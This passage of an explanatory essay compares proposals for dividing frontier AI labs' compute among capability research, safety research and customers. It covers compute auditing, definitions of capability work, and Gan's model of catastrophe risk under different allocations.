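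Most of the compute taken from capability research in this example goes to customers rather than safety. Customers' share rises from about a fifth to 51%, which accounts for some 30 of the 46 percentage points cut from capability research. This makes the plan easier for a company to accept, since it can sell the extra capacity. Slowing capability research and funding safety research are still separate decisions, because a company could cut capability research by more than two-thirds while adding almost nothing to safety research.

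So that auditors could check the figures, each company would keep a database that accounts for every hour of chip time. For a research job, the entry would list the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any further jobs and agents the job started. Without those links, an auditor might see thousands of small experiments and never find that a single instruction to an agent started them all. For work on customers' requests, the entry would show the model, the account, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on it. In the illustration, customer conversations that feed back into training make up 2% of all compute, and Dean and Larsen appear to count these towards the 66%.

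The company would next convert all its chips to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios. The ratios matter because a company could hide some of its capability research by running it on its newest chips and rating those chips too low. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

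The disclosure would describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the company had wrongly labelled 10% of the compute outside that category, the chance that at least one of the 30 came from the mislabelled part would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be 45%. The sample would probably include a project from a large deception but might miss a small one, and someone would still have to recognise the project as capability work from its description.

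Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. A company might rent compute that appears in none of its records, or describe capability work as something else. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under such pressure. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%, still far below 66%. But six points is more than the 4% of compute that the example company used for all non-capability research before pacing. Auditors could therefore confirm that capability research had fallen by more than half and still be unable to tell whether safety research had doubled.

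### Where capability research ends

Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They concede that they can't define the category precisely. They mainly want to prevent a company from gaining much capability from compute it has placed in another category.

This rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which presumably counts a project that mainly helps safety as safety. Training on human feedback (RLHF), some of the best-known safety research, also made models more useful, so it would have counted against the 20%. A manager with a fixed allowance of capability compute would have had to choose between RLHF and a project that improved capability alone. People who hold the mutual-support view should find this troubling, because the projects they value most would have to compete for the smallest allowance. People who hold the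 separation view have more reason to welcome it, since it protects the projects that no product team would fund.

One strong argument for defining capability work broadly is that if helping safety were enough to exempt a project, everyone in the company would claim that their project helped safety.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid having to decide which research counts as safety research. Each company would have to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research, and auditors would make sure that it published all the code and results from that share, with few exceptions. A company that hid a valuable capability advance in this share would be giving it to its rivals. The exceptions are a weakness, because researchers who study how to break a model's safeguards against biological weapons have good reason not to publish, and a company could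 use the same reason to keep other work secret.

Under a proposal from the think tank IFP, policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Incentives would push a company's compute and staff towards safety research, or towards wider use of existing AI, only once the company crossed a threshold. This avoids slowing down before there is a clear danger, but it depends on measuring the danger in time, which Anthropic had repeatedly found difficult under its scaling policy.

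### Who should pay for extra safety compute

These plans mostly take compute from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) asks whether taking it from customers might sacrifice less. He models a single company that divides its compute among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). At this "full speed", the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. Safety gets 9% of the modelled company's research compute, somewhat more than Anthropic's 6%.

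The speed of capability research depends on how good the current AI is at research and on how much compute it has:

speed = research ability of current AI × √(share for capability research × total compute)

Research speed scales with the square root of the research share, so halving the share reduces the speed to 71% of its original level. Total compute doubles every six months, and by the end of the 18 months AI does research ten times as fast with the same compute.

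The danger in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control. Some of the risk builds up each month that people use a capable AI, and some comes from each increase in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Slowing down lets safety researchers learn more before each increase, but it also gives the monthly risk longer to build up at each level. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk.

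A regulator chooses the allocation with the lowest chance of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received at full speed, about two months' worth, and no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan measures the value of services as the square root of the compute customers get. By this measure, a constant cut in customers' share of compute from 45% to about 35% would reach the 11.5% limit and let the company triple safety research's share from 5% to about 15%.

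If the compute for safety comes from customers' share, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the company will free when it finishes developing its most advanced AI and no longer needs capability research. The choice therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use. Customers start with 45% of the total, and ending capability research frees another 50% of the total. If customers could use more than about 37% of what is freed, raising their share above 63.5% of the total, they would lose a lot from delay, and the compute for safety should come from their share. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research too.

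Gan cites Anthropic's statements to investors, which describe its compute as one pool that it can direct to any purpose and say that demand has usually exceeded supply. But Anthropic also warns that it may end up with computing facilities poorly suited to its needs, as could happen when a company no longer needs chips it bought for training.

### From 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%

Gan starts with two judgements of the chance of catastrophe at full speed. Safety research funded by customers, with much of the spending early, reduces that chance from 75% to 51% under the more pessimistic judgement and from 25% to 14% under the more optimistic one.

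The two falls are nearly the same in proportion, although the first looks much larger. Surviving the whole period requires surviving every month of it, so the monthly chances of survival multiply and the monthly hazards add up. If the hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so H is −ln(1 − probability of catastrophe).

| Starting judgement | Probability at full speed | H | Probability with extra safety research | H | Share of H that remains |
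|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 75% | 1.39 | 51% | 0.71 | 51% |
| Optimistic | 25% | 0.29 | 14% | 0.15 | 52% |

In both cases, extra safety research removes about half the cumulative hazard. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on how to divide the compute, and Gan's funding threshold is the same in both. They would still disagree about whether to go ahead, because halving the hazard of a very dangerous project leaves a slightly more than 50% chance of catastrophe.

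Timing explains part of the gain. Suppose a safety finding halves all later hazard. It removes 0.65 if researchers find it while 1.30 of the original 1.39 still lies ahead, but only 0.40 if they find it when 0.80 lies ahead. Taking compute from customers early also hurts them less, because a unit of compute serves them better once models have improved. With good timing, taking compute only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best policy Gan tested that also slows capability research.

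### The assumptions behind Gan's result

The advice to take compute from customers depends heavily on the starting shares. When capability research uses more than about 64% of the compute, a cut there causes less delay, and it becomes the better source even if customers could use everything it frees. Gan notes that, according to one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Dean and Larsen's illustrative company, at 64% to 66%, is also at or past this point. For companies like these, Gan's model supports taking compute from capability research, as Dean and Larsen propose. The model also supports this if a regulator lets customers lose more services. At three times the baseline limit, customers' share of the compute would have to exceed 100% for them to be the better source, which is impossible.

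The 75% and 25% figures are judgements, and Gan does not present them as estimates. He also assumes that the danger from AI ends when development does, and that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute, regardless of the total amount. Both assumptions favour devoting compute to safety early. If researchers can learn how to control the most capable systems only by studying them, safety compute used in the first months will produce less knowledge than the model predicts.

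The model accounts for rivals only through its 12-month limit on delay, which may be too long. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones. Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of how Dean and Larsen's cut would affect that lead. A company that would finish in 18 months with 66% of its compute in capability research would take about 25 months with 20%. Its speed would immediately fall to 55% of its earlier level, but growth in compute would make up some of the loss. The seven-month delay would use up the American lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. ChinaTalk argues that they probably wouldn't, because they rely on following American companies closely and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't. On that view, limiting American compute would shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

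The most important question is whether safety research also advances capability. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the share given to safety before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also speeds up capability. If it does, the planned shares no longer determine when new capabilities arrive or how much customers lose, and an allocation that seemed to fit the limits may not.

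The effect could be small when measured in compute. If a company moved ten percentage points of its compute from customers to safety, and half of that compute helped capability research as much as ordinary research compute does, the company would finish only about 16 days sooner. But RLHF shows why compute may be the wrong measure. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took very little computation, yet it made the model far more useful to customers. A regulator who measured only compute would have classed it as a small safety project.
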